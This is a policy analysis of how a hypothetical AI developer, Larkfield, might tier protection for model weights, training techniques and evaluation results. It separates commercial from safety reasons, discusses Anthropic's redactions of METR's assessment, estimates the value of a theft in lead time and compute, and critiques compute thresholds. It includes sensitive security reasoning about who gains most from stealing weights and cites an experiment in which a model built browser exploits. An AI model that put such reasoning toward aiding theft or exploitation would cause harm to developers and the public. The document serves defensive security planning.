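A second independent scorer helps most when the two scorers compare their reasons. After talking, the attorneys agreed completely and discovered that many of their disputes had involved one kind of document, talking points for officials about to appear in public. A written rule for talking points would have prevented those disputes. Larkfield can prevent repeat disputes by adding an anchor whenever two scorers disagree for a reason likely to recur.

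The two scorers should come from different backgrounds, since people from the same profession may well agree because they share a blind spot. At RAND's workshop on insights, several experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that costly physical defences were worthwhile, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential, though they were judging defences rather than assets. Neither scorer should own the asset. The owner should supply facts, such as how long the work took and which rivals have published something similar.

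Larkfield's scorers should agree on one score for harm and one for uplift, then take the higher of the two. Taking the highest score that any scorer gave would score too many assets too high. Suppose an asset deserves a 2 for both harm and uplift, and each scorer has a one-in-five chance of scoring either criterion too high. Two scorers produce four scores. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one score is too high is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%, so taking the highest of the four would score most such assets too high.

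If the scorers can't agree, they can record a range. A harm score of "3 to 4" for the biology results needs no more discussion if both values lead to the same tier, but an uplift score of "2 to 4" for the reinforcement-learning technique probably needs more. Larkfield could bring in a third scorer, or describe what the technique achieves to an engineer who has never seen it and ask how long it would take to work out. Until the score is settled, Larkfield can keep the technique in the stricter tier and set a deadline for the decision.

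## Commercial secrecy and public safety as separate reasons for protection

Larkfield uses the higher of an asset's harm and uplift scores, so an asset that scores 4 for harm goes into the same tier as one that scores 4 for uplift. The company's reasons for guarding them differ, because commercial secrecy protects the owner's advantage over its rivals and public safety protects people outside the company, whoever owns the asset.

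The difference matters when somebody wants to relax the protection. A company may publish, license or trade away its own commercial advantage, but it has no such right over other people's safety. The two reasons also call for keeping out different people. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, recommends that once AI can automate research, developers should protect their weights from the strongest plausible attackers outside "a credible industry-wide safety regime". Developers within such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats. That is reasonable if the aim is safety, but a company protecting its commercial advantage may have the most to fear from theft by a responsible, well-run competitor.

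Two hypothetical cases help to separate the reasons. There is a safety reason to protect an asset if somebody would still have to guard it even if Larkfield closed and had no business left to protect. There is a commercial reason if Larkfield would still mind the theft of the asset when the only possible thief was a rival at least as careful as Larkfield.

### What trade-secret law covers

Trade secret law covers the commercial reason. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. It must also have actual or potential economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The European Union's 2016 trade secrets directive is similar. The information must not be generally known or easily accessible to people who normally work with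 that kind of material, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Neither law generally prohibits a rival from inventing the same thing independently or working it out from a product it bought.

Neither definition mentions harm to the public, so a launch date can be a trade secret, while instructions for making a pathogen might not qualify if they have no commercial value.

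The requirement for reasonable measures encourages companies to label many documents confidential. A court looks at those measures only after something has been taken, and the company can't know in advance which document that will be. No official examines trade secrets beforehand and rejects the weak ones, as a patent office does with inventions. Stamping a file "confidential" takes almost no effort, and leaving it unstamped could help the other side in a lawsuit, so a cautious lawyer will recommend stamping nearly everything.

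That advice has limits, because a company that sues has to identify what it lost. When the driverless-car company Waymo sued Uber in 2017, alleging that a former engineer had taken about 14,000 files, it claimed more than 100 trade secrets. The judge told it to choose fewer than ten for trial, and the companies settled in 2018. If every page has a label, staff also can't use the labels to see which pages matter.

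A developer can follow the lawyer's advice without letting it decide the tiers. Passwords, confidentiality agreements and access limits will often count as reasonable measures, and a low tier can include all of them. The word "confidential" on a document then means that Larkfield wants to keep its legal rights. Larkfield chooses the document's tier separately, based on what a thief would gain.

### Four combinations

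Either reason can apply without the other, which gives four cases.

| Reasons that apply | Larkfield's asset | If Larkfield closed tomorrow | If a careful rival stole it | Who should approve sharing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Unreleased frontier model | Still dangerous | Larkfield would lose its lead | Business and safety managers together |
| Commercial only | Next year's compute and release plan | Of no importance | The rival could time its own launch to match | Business managers |
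| Safety only | Detailed results of biology tests | Still dangerous | Larkfield would lose little | Safety managers |
| Neither | Draft safety paper | Harmless | Larkfield would lose little, since it intends to publish | The paper's authors |

Larkfield has to consider both reasons when deciding how to protect the unreleased model. It might be willing to license the weights to a partner for a good price, but the partner would also have to guard them well enough to protect the public. If rivals caught up and the model lost its commercial value, it could still belong in a strict tier for safety reasons.

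The release plan is simpler because Larkfield can show it to a chip supplier under a confidentiality agreement, or announce the launch early if that suits its marketing.

Safety-only assets are the easiest to neglect, because no sales team will complain if they leak and trade-secret law may offer little help. The biology results therefore need a named owner. Safety can also be a reason to share them. Government specialists preparing for an outbreak may need to know what the model can explain, so withholding the results from everyone could leave the public less safe. Larkfield would have to hand them over securely and could not publish them.

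An asset in the last row still gets the same basic protection as every other asset, and someone should check that the draft paper does not reproduce the biology answers or describe the unpublished training technique. Embarrassment is neither a commercial secret in this sense nor a danger to the public. If the paper reveals that one of Larkfield's safeguards failed, the company may want to delay it to avoid bad press, but it has a safety reason to do so only while the flaw can still be exploited.

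### The evidence Anthropic withheld

The two reasons are harder to separate when the secret is evidence about a danger. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing research and development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

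METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential material that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it noted that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations. A reader who saw that evidence might have reached a different conclusion, but the public cannot check whether this is the case.

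The details matter because Anthropic's policy uses a similar figure. One way to meet its threshold for automated AI research is for the company to observe or expect the rate of progress to double, where automation could plausibly explain the doubling. The two figures are not directly comparable because the policy measures progress in AI's overall capabilities, but a range of 1.3 to 3 leaves plenty of room for argument about whether progress has doubled. METR has also disagreed with Anthropic on a related judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

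A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report on 27 November, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, said that the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case against publishing the material, but argued that MPs could still be shown it in confidence. Byrne also said that the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

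Anthropic's policy gives four reasons for redacting its own risk reports, though it does not treat the list as complete:

- to comply with the law or with contracts, including export controls and national security restrictions
- to protect intellectual property, such as training methods and trade secrets
- to avoid publishing information that someone could exploit to cause harm
- to protect individuals' privacy

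These rules show which reasons the company recognises, though they do not govern METR's assessment. The second reason is commercial, the third and fourth protect other people, and the first can do either, depending on the law or contract. The explanation that information "could accelerate other AI developers" would fit the second if the worry is that rivals will catch up with Anthropic, or the third if the worry is that faster progress elsewhere would endanger the public. White's letter does not make clear which Anthropic meant, and Anthropic may well have meant both.

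On either reading, the argument against publication is stronger than the argument against giving the committee a confidential copy. MPs do not compete with Anthropic, and the committee wants the evidence so that it can judge risks to the public. The remaining objection is that the material might leak, but Anthropic says it would not redact what it shares with the outside reviewers of its risk reports merely "to reduce the risk of a leak". Its policy allows it to withhold information from them only to comply with legal prohibitions or preserve its legal rights, for example if sharing something would endanger its right to treat it as confidential. Anthropic expects such cases to be uncommon.

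Those reviewers have to agree to keep confidential information secret. A parliamentary committee is not one of them, so Anthropic may reasonably want similar assurances before it hands anything over. It can also point out that it let an independent organisation see the evidence, and that METR was free to report the redactions. But White's letter gives no reason why a confidential arrangement with the committee would not work.

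### Whether spreading efficiency gains does harm

Anthropic's explanation counts as a safety reason only if faster progress by other developers is bad for the public. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no side on whether to spread or control broad improvements in AI, which they call a "highly contested" question. They accept that the spread of such improvements usually harms the company that found them.

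The first reason to control these techniques is their value. If the computing work needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, efficiency improves roughly threefold a year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that the computing work used to train frontier models has itself grown about fivefold a year. Together, those rates give a fifteenfold yearly increase in effective computing work. A developer that can't buy enough chips could use stolen techniques to make up part of the difference. The study gives the example of DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the computing work and budget, partly because of better algorithms. But DeepSeek's reported cost of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million, so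 efficient methods had not removed its need for chips.

Control might also give developers more time for safety work. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to install safeguards while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. By the same logic, a leaked technique that helps a careless developer catch up would leave a careful one less time for this work. Inexpensive techniques that a small team can apply to a public model are a more direct danger if they help people without specialist training make weapons.

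However, the same efficiency gains make useful AI cheaper, and openness lets outsiders test and build on a result. Some techniques also make models behave better, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that anyone who had stolen this technique before publication could have greatly improved the usability and alignment (roughly, how well a model does what people intend) of every language model they trained afterwards. They use it to show how valuable a stolen insight can be. It illustrates the public benefit of publication equally well, since its developers published it and other companies could then use it to make their own models better behaved.

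Whether secrecy makes the public safer depends partly on what the owner does with its lead. If Larkfield spent six extra months testing safeguards, secrecy might make the public safer, but if it spent them training an even stronger model, secrecy would mainly benefit Larkfield. The effect also depends on the technique. One that improves medical reasoning has very different consequences from one that makes weapons easier to build, and a developer can judge such techniques individually. For general efficiency gains, there are plausible arguments for and against secrecy, but little direct evidence for either side. A developer should therefore not assume that anything useful to a rival is also a danger to the public.

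### Recording the reason beside the tier

Beside each asset's tier, the developer should record each reason that applies in one sentence, stating what advantage the company would lose if the reason is commercial, or who would be hurt and how if it is safety. The entry should also keep the separate scores for harm and uplift, so that if one reason no longer applies, the company can see which tier the other still justifies.

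The rule works well for Larkfield's simpler assets. If a government laboratory asks for the biology results, the entry reads "safety: answers could help someone make a pathogen", so Larkfield can send the results to specialists who will guard them, and its commercial staff have no grounds to object. If a journalist asks for the release plan, the entry reads "commercial: a rival could time its launch to match ours", so Larkfield may refuse but can't give public safety as the reason.

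The explanation for the METR redactions, that the material "could accelerate other AI developers", would not be an acceptable entry, because it specifies neither the advantage that would be lost nor who would be harmed. Larkfield would have to write something like "commercial: rivals would save months of work", or "safety: developers with weaker safeguards would reach dangerous capabilities sooner", or both. An outsider could then challenge each claim separately. Such entries needn't reveal the secret, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without giving away what Anthropic had removed. Entries about that kind of material would have to be vaguer, and so less useful.

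Staff who want to avoid questions could also misuse the rule by claiming a safety reason for everything, because "safety" sounds better than "commercial". Requiring them to name the harm makes that harder, as does a second opinion from someone who gains nothing from the secrecy. Anthropic has a version of this check for its risk reports. It says it will disclose each redaction and aim to justify it briefly, and it asks outside reviewers whether they agree with the justifications and whether the redactions reasonably balance the company's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency. But a full outside review is automatic only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions for themselves. Anthropic also commits to a review whenever its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which approves its choice of outside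 reviewers, asks for one, though that review may be private or cover only part of a report.

Recording the reasons does not determine how much weight each deserves. Anthropic and the Commons committee could agree on every entry and still disagree about the confidential copy. Larkfield will face the same difficulty with its unpublished reinforcement-learning technique. The commercial reason is clear, since the technique would save a rival months of failed experiments. The safety reason depends on the unsettled argument about spreading efficiency gains, so Larkfield should record it as "disputed" and say what would settle it, such as a test of whether the technique makes a freely available model better at dangerous biology. Until Larkfield runs that test, it can keep the technique in the tier that its uplift score justifies, but it should not cite public safety as a reason to withhold evidence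 about the technique from a regulator.

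## Estimating the value of a theft in lead time and replacement compute

Larkfield's commercial reason for guarding its reinforcement-learning technique is that a thief would save months of failed experiments. A two-month saving would justify much less security spending than a twelve-month one, so the company needs to quantify the saving for its most valuable assets. It can estimate lead time, which is how many months sooner a rival reaches a given capability because of a theft. It can also estimate replacement compute, which is the computing work the rival would need to reproduce the asset at the time of the theft. Both measure what a competitor gains, so the company can use them to refine the uplift score but not the harm score.

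### Lead time for stolen weights

To estimate lead time for weights, a developer needs a common scale for comparing models. The research group Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score. The record on this index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The formula is:

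Lead time in months = 12 × (stolen model's score − thief's best score) ÷ points gained per year

Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026 and scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If a thief's best model was as good as GPT-6 Astra, stealing Claude Fable 5.2 would have gained them 5 points. At a rate of 14 points a year, that is a lead time of about 4.3 months.

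The theft would have been worth far less to OpenAI. Eight days after Fable's release, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it on Epoch AI's index, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes them as the top two models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) still places GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2 on a different index. But OpenAI must already have had GPT-6.2 Astra in some form on 9 November, so the estimate of 4.3 months was too high for OpenAI even on the day when the public scores supported it.

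The thief's score in the formula should therefore be the score of the best model it will have, released or not, by the time it could use the stolen one. A developer can't look this up, but it can make a reasonable guess from how often the thief releases models and how much each one improves on the last.

The lead time gained from a theft also depends on the rival. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. A rival with that model and no better one in development would gain 8 points from Fable 5.2, or 6.9 months. The same file could therefore give a thief anywhere from almost no lead time to seven months, and a developer choosing a tier should use the figure for the plausible thief that would gain most.

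### How much error the answer contains

An estimate like 4.3 months has a wide margin of error. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the strongest models extend about 3 points on either side of the score. If both scores in the example had that margin and their errors were independent, the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 9 points, and the lead time from under a month to about eight months.

Scores also change after publication. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, three points lower than in November. With the November score, the lead time would have been 6.9 months instead of 4.3.

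Epoch AI's latest scoring method allows a more direct check because it gives the probability that one model is better than another. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A company that had GPT-6 Astra would therefore have roughly a one-in-four chance of gaining anything overall from stealing Opus 5.5.

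A model that trails a rival's overall can also be ahead in one skill. In Lee's comparison, Fable 5.1 was 2 points behind GPT-6 Astra overall but 3 points ahead on software engineering. A rival planning to sell a coding assistant might still have wanted Fable 5.1's weights, so a developer should repeat the calculation for any skill that earns it a lot of money.

The yearly rise is uncertain too. Before reasoning models, the record rose by only 6 points a year, and at that pace a 5-point gap would have meant a ten-month lead. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, argues that the industry-wide trend masks differences between companies. According to the thread, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025 but is now faster than OpenAI's. Lead time depends on how long the thief would take to close the gap, so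 the estimate should use the thief's own rate of progress. A rival gaining 7 points a year would need 8.6 months to make up 5 points.

Progress may also have sped up recently, which would shorten every lead time. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to record-setting models up to June 2026, predicts a score of about 168 for mid-November, and the upper bound of its 90% prediction interval is 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the top of that interval. If the true pace were now 28 points a year, its 5-point lead would equal only about two months of progress. However, Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable's score is a single data point.

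### Lead time for a developer of open-weight models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days for companies that publish their weights. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had matched its score on an index by Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. On these figures, stealing the leading proprietary model would save a developer in Moonshot's position about three months and one in Amazon's position almost six.

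These lags grow by a day every day until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lags measure how long ago another company reached Kimi's level, whereas lead time is how long Moonshot will take to reach Fable 5.2's level. The two are equal only if Moonshot keeps pace.

An earlier Kimi model allows a rough check. Epoch AI's September data give Kimi K3 a score of 157.33 and Claude Fable 5, then the leader, 162.48. At 14 points a year, that gap equals 4.4 months. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to pass Kimi K3's score on the same index, 133 days before Kimi K3 came out, which is also 4.4 months. But on the index Raschka used, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at launch, or about 3.1 months, so the estimate here depended more on the index than on the method.

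The lag is longer for some dangerous skills. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for hacking, had reached the level of proprietary models from six to seven months earlier. Even so, in an Epoch AI experiment described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM-5.3 used published security fixes to build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. A criminal who wants attacks of that kind can download a model instead of stealing one.

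The best downloadable model, or open-weight baseline, also limits what a newcomer can gain from a theft. A company that has never trained a large model might need years to build something like Fable 5.2, but it can download Kimi K3.1 Pro today, so it starts about three months behind the frontier if it has the chips to run the model. If the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing, the most a newcomer could gain from a theft would grow each month.

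### Replacement compute and the rate of efficiency gains

Lead time depends on the thief's position, while replacement compute starts from the asset. As developers find more efficient methods, the work needed to reproduce an old model shrinks:

Replacement compute = original compute ÷ (yearly efficiency gain)^(years since training)

Suppose a developer trained a model with 10²⁷ operations (individual calculations, such as multiplying two numbers). If efficiency improves threefold a year, a rival could match that model with about 3.3 × 10²⁶ operations a year later, and about 1.1 × 10²⁶ after two years. By this estimate, reproducing Larkfield's two-year-old flagship would take only a ninth of its original compute. Some laws cover models based on their training compute, but the figure used is the original one, which doesn't fall as efficiency improves.

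The developer has to decide whether original compute includes earlier experiments as well as the final training run. For a rival that already knew DeepSeek's methods, the final training run of V3 alone would be a fair measure of replacement compute, because the rival could have skipped most of the earlier experiments. A rival that didn't know the methods would have had to do much of that research too.

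The threefold rate is rounded up from 2.8 a year, the equivalent of halving every eight months, and it rests on data that end in 2023, before reasoning models. The main study that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite on this kind of progress is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024). They also cite *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) for the same rate, but that paper is about the falling cost of inference, which means running a finished model. The agreement between the old and new figures is therefore mildly reassuring, not a direct check on the efficiency of training today.

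Until a better estimate is available, a developer can check how much its answer depends on the rate. The table shows this for a run of 10²⁷ operations. The twofold and tenfold rates are illustrative.

| Assumed yearly gain | Replacement compute after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Tenfold | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |

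The highest estimate is five times the lowest after one year and 25 times the lowest after two, so replacement compute is a more useful measure for recent models than for old ones.

The price of using a finished model is the wrong basis for this formula, although its much faster rate of decline is often cited in discussions of AI efficiency. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In one of their examples, a 75% score on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. Such prices can fall because companies accept smaller profits, and Roodman and Bye suggest that competition may explain why prices drop fastest just after a new level of performance appears. They can also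 fall because a company has distilled a large model into one that is cheaper to run, but someone had to train the large one first. Dividing 10²⁷ by 13 instead of 3 would give 7.7 × 10²⁵, less than a quarter of the estimate at the threefold rate.

The 13-fold figure is useful instead for valuing a theft by someone who only wants to avoid paying for access. A 13-fold yearly fall cuts a price by a factor of 169 over two years. Work that cost $1,000 on Larkfield's old flagship when it was new would now cost about $6 elsewhere, so hardly anyone would break in to save the money. Roodman and Bye found that the decline slows as a performance level ages, to less than fivefold a year once the level is two years old, so a thief's saving shrinks more slowly for older models.

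### Valuing an insight as a compute multiplier

Because an algorithmic insight has no benchmark score, a developer can value it by its compute multiplier, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed for a given result. Engineers can measure this by training small models with and without the technique and comparing how much compute each method needs to reach the same performance. They should repeat the test at several model sizes, since a technique may help small models more than large ones.

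The multiplier can then be converted into money or time:

Saving per run = cost of the run × (1 − 1 ÷ multiplier)

Months of progress = 12 × log(multiplier) ÷ log(yearly gain)

A technique with a multiplier of 2 halves the computing work, so it saves $250 million on every $500 million run. If efficiency improves threefold a year, it is also worth about 7.6 months of progress, because the industry would take that long to double its efficiency by other means. (The eight-month halving time gives eight months. The difference comes from rounding 2.8 up to 3.)

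The 7.6-month figure is based on improvements in methods alone. Training compute also grows fivefold a year, and together the two increase effective computing work about 15-fold a year. A developer growing at that rate doubles its effective computing work every 3.1 months anyway, so a multiplier of 2 puts it only 3.1 months ahead of where it would have been. The table shows both cases.

| Multiplier | Saving on a $500 million run | Months gained if the thief can't add chips | Months gained if its compute grows fivefold a year |
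|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $45 million | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 1.25 | $100 million | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | $250 million | 7.6 | 3.1 |
| 5 | $400 million | 17.6 | 7.1 |

A stolen technique therefore saves the most time for a company that can't get more chips, for example because of export controls.

Applying a technique's multiplier to the whole training run is a common mistake when the technique improves only part of it. Suppose Larkfield's reinforcement-learning technique makes that stage of training twice as efficient, and the stage accounts for 40% of the compute in a full run. The technique then cuts the run's total compute by 20%, which is a multiplier of 1.25. It would save a rival $100 million on a $500 million run, whereas applying a multiplier of 2 to the whole run would give $250 million. If reinforcement learning took up a larger share of future runs, the technique would become more valuable,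 though its multiplier for the whole run could never exceed 2.

This method doesn't work for a technique that lets a model do something the previous technique could not achieve with any amount of compute, because there is no ratio to calculate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that techniques applied after the main training can bring large jumps in capability at low cost. For such techniques, a developer can instead measure how many points each one adds on a capability index and use the lead-time formula.

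### Chips, independent discovery and tacit skill

These formulas describe a thief who can use the asset immediately and would not otherwise have had it. Few thieves are in that position, so a developer has to correct the results.

When estimating the value of a stolen insight, the most important correction is usually for the thief's supply of chips. A rival whose chips can perform 10²⁵ useful operations a day would need 100 days for a run of 10²⁷ operations, and a technique with a multiplier of 2 would save it 50. A rival with a fifth as many chips would need 500 days and save 250. A rival limited to 10²³ operations a day would need 27 years, or nearly 14 with the technique, so the technique would have no practical use to it in a run that large. The useful saving is greatest for a thief who has enough chips to finish the run but not enough to finish it quickly.

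National figures give a rough idea of who those thieves are. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. China's share is still plenty for large training runs, though a single Chinese company would have only part of it.

Running stolen weights takes far fewer chips than training the model. But a rival that can run only a few hundred copies can't serve millions of customers, so the lead-time formula overstates the rival's commercial gain. An intelligence service that wants the model for its own staff may need no more than a few hundred copies.

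The next correction is for independent discovery. A rival that steals a technique gains only until it would have found the technique itself or read about it in a paper. If the rival trains a $500 million model every six months and would have found a technique with a multiplier of 2 after a year, the theft saves it $250 million on each of two runs, or $500 million in all. If there is an even chance that the rival already has the technique, the expected saving falls to $250 million.

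Tacit skill is knowledge that people have but have not written down, such as which odd readings during training are harmless and which mean the run is failing. A thief with only the documents has to learn this by trial and error, and the developer should deduct that time from the estimate. If a rival needed two months to get a stolen technique working, a benefit of 7.6 months would shrink to 5.6. The deduction is much smaller if a researcher takes the technique to a new employer, because the researcher brings the tacit skill too.

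If a thief without chips or skilled staff is likely to sell the asset, Larkfield should do the calculation for the buyer.

Some corrections increase the estimate. The lead-time formula measures only how soon a thief reaches the stolen model's level, but the thief could also use the model to write code and run experiments for its own next model. The compute an insight saves on one training run may be a small part of the total saving, since the thief can reuse the insight in later models.

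### Whether to put a number on a theft

These calculations need so many corrections that they may not be worth doing. Forecasters have attempted them, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite one quantitative study, the *Security Forecast* that Romeo Dean wrote in April 2025 for AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress. In their own study, they list weaknesses and safeguards instead, and write that they "do not attempt to assess or quantify the impact" of stealing particular insights.

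That was a reasonable decision for a study meant for every developer, because the value of a stolen insight depends so much on who gets it. RAND did not rule out estimating the value, and a single developer is better placed to try. It knows what its training runs cost, can measure its own multipliers, and has some idea which rivals are short of chips. Choosing a tier for an insight already involves judging what it is worth, so the developer can't avoid the question.

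The estimates can separate an asset that would save a rival a few weeks from one that would save it a year, which is often enough to choose a tier, but they are too rough to rank an asset that saves four months above one that saves three. Larkfield should record each estimate as a range, along with the rival, date and rates it assumed, so that someone can redo the calculation when a rival releases a new model.

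The range narrows the earlier disagreement over whether the reinforcement-learning technique's uplift score should be 2, 3 or 4. The technique's multiplier is 1.25 now and could approach 2 if reinforcement learning came to dominate training, so stealing it would gain a well-supplied rival one to three months. A score of 4 means that a theft would let a rival match or overtake Larkfield's best model. If that model is at least four months ahead of the nearest well-supplied rival, the technique alone would not close the gap, and the scorers need only choose between 2 and 3.

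## Why size and training compute do not show which weights need protection

Parameter count and training compute are not safe guides to how strictly a developer should guard a model's weights. Parameter count is the number of weights in a model, and training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. A developer may be tempted to rank its models by one of these numbers because it already has them, while scoring harm and estimating lead time take tests and argument. Governments have also written training compute into law.

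### The attraction of counting operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the case for thresholds based on training compute. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, which can do more damage if misused. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, because it has to budget for the chips, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. Compute is also hard to game. A company might lower its model's score on one benchmark without making the model much weaker, but with a given design and training method, less compute produces a weaker model. A threshold also spares small companies, since the chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations would have cost about $70 million at 2024 prices.

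Parameter count is even simpler, because engineers set it when they design the model. But it doesn't reflect how much data the model was trained on, and the EU uses it as only one of several criteria.

The EU's main threshold is 10²⁵ training operations. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and a company above it can argue that its model poses no such risk. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to report on models above 10²⁶ operations.

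People disagree about what to count toward a model's training compute. The EU includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, while Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. If a company used 7 × 10²⁴ operations on the main run and 4 × 10²⁴ on having another model write training text, the total would exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ only if the generated text were counted.

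### The US export rule on model weights

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, began using training compute to decide which weights to protect. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export a model's unpublished weights if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. For most destinations, the bureau would deny licences by default. It called compute "a reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures as they became available.

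The bureau wrote that models below 10²⁶ operations had already "shown concerning capabilities". It also wrote that controls on these models would not work, because copies were stored across the world and foreign companies offered similar models. It therefore set the threshold where control was still possible, and models below it may also be dangerous.

The rule also exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best published one. The second exemption resembles the replaceability ceiling. But the bureau planned to compare models on an aggregate of common benchmarks, so a closed model that was mediocre overall but outstanding at virology could have escaped control. A company could also have privately trained a published model further with at least 2 × 10²⁵ operations without a licence. That is twice the EU's threshold for a whole model, and would have been ample to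 teach the model something dangerous.

The rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) told enforcement staff not to enforce it. The bureau formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that the government had never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the control on model weights among the parts removed. In the 2025 announcement, the bureau objected to the burden on companies and the harm to US diplomacy. It did not argue that compute was a poor measure of danger, so the withdrawal is not evidence for or against that view.

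### A small model that overtakes a large one

A rough formula gives the training compute of a language model:

Training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads, and active parameters are the ones it uses for each token. The 6 stands for about two operations per parameter to process a token and four to work out how to adjust the weights.

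The table compares two invented models. Model B is two years newer than Model A, and both use all their parameters for every token.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 400 billion | 30 billion |
| Training tokens | 10 trillion | 40 trillion |
| Training compute | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 7.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Position relative to the EU line | Above | Below |
| Compute needed to match it with Model A's methods | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 6.5 × 10²⁵ |

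If training efficiency improves threefold a year, each operation in B's training achieved as much as nine in A's, so matching B with A's methods would take 2.7 times the compute that went into A. A developer that sorted by size or by compute would still guard A more strictly.

This estimate may overrate B. The threefold rate comes from older data, and B was trained on 1,333 tokens per parameter, compared with 25 for A. Companies train small models on so much text because small models are cheap to run, but each extra token improves the model less. Still, B would match A even if two years of progress had made each operation only 3.3 times as productive, which requires improvement by a factor of about 1.8 per year.

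B is not necessarily more dangerous than A, because A's training data might have included virology papers that B's did not. But a developer can't put B in a looser tier just because its total is lower.

B is also easier to steal because its file is about a thirteenth the size of A's, and a thief could run it on much cheaper hardware. If tests show that the two models are equally dangerous, B needs tighter limits on outgoing data.

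Puri (2026) notes in *Small models, big threats* that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 performs about as well as the original GPT-4 on many benchmarks, at roughly a fifteenth of the price. Prices also depend on profit margins, so the lower price is only indirect evidence that GPT-4.1 is smaller or took less compute to train.

Using benchmark results for more than 5,000 downloadable language models, Puri found that the number of parameters needed for an average score of 35% on six tests fell about tenfold in a year. This is stronger evidence against using parameter count than against using training compute, because small models may have caught up partly by training on more data, as B did. Puri also cautions that developers may have tuned some models to do well on the tests.

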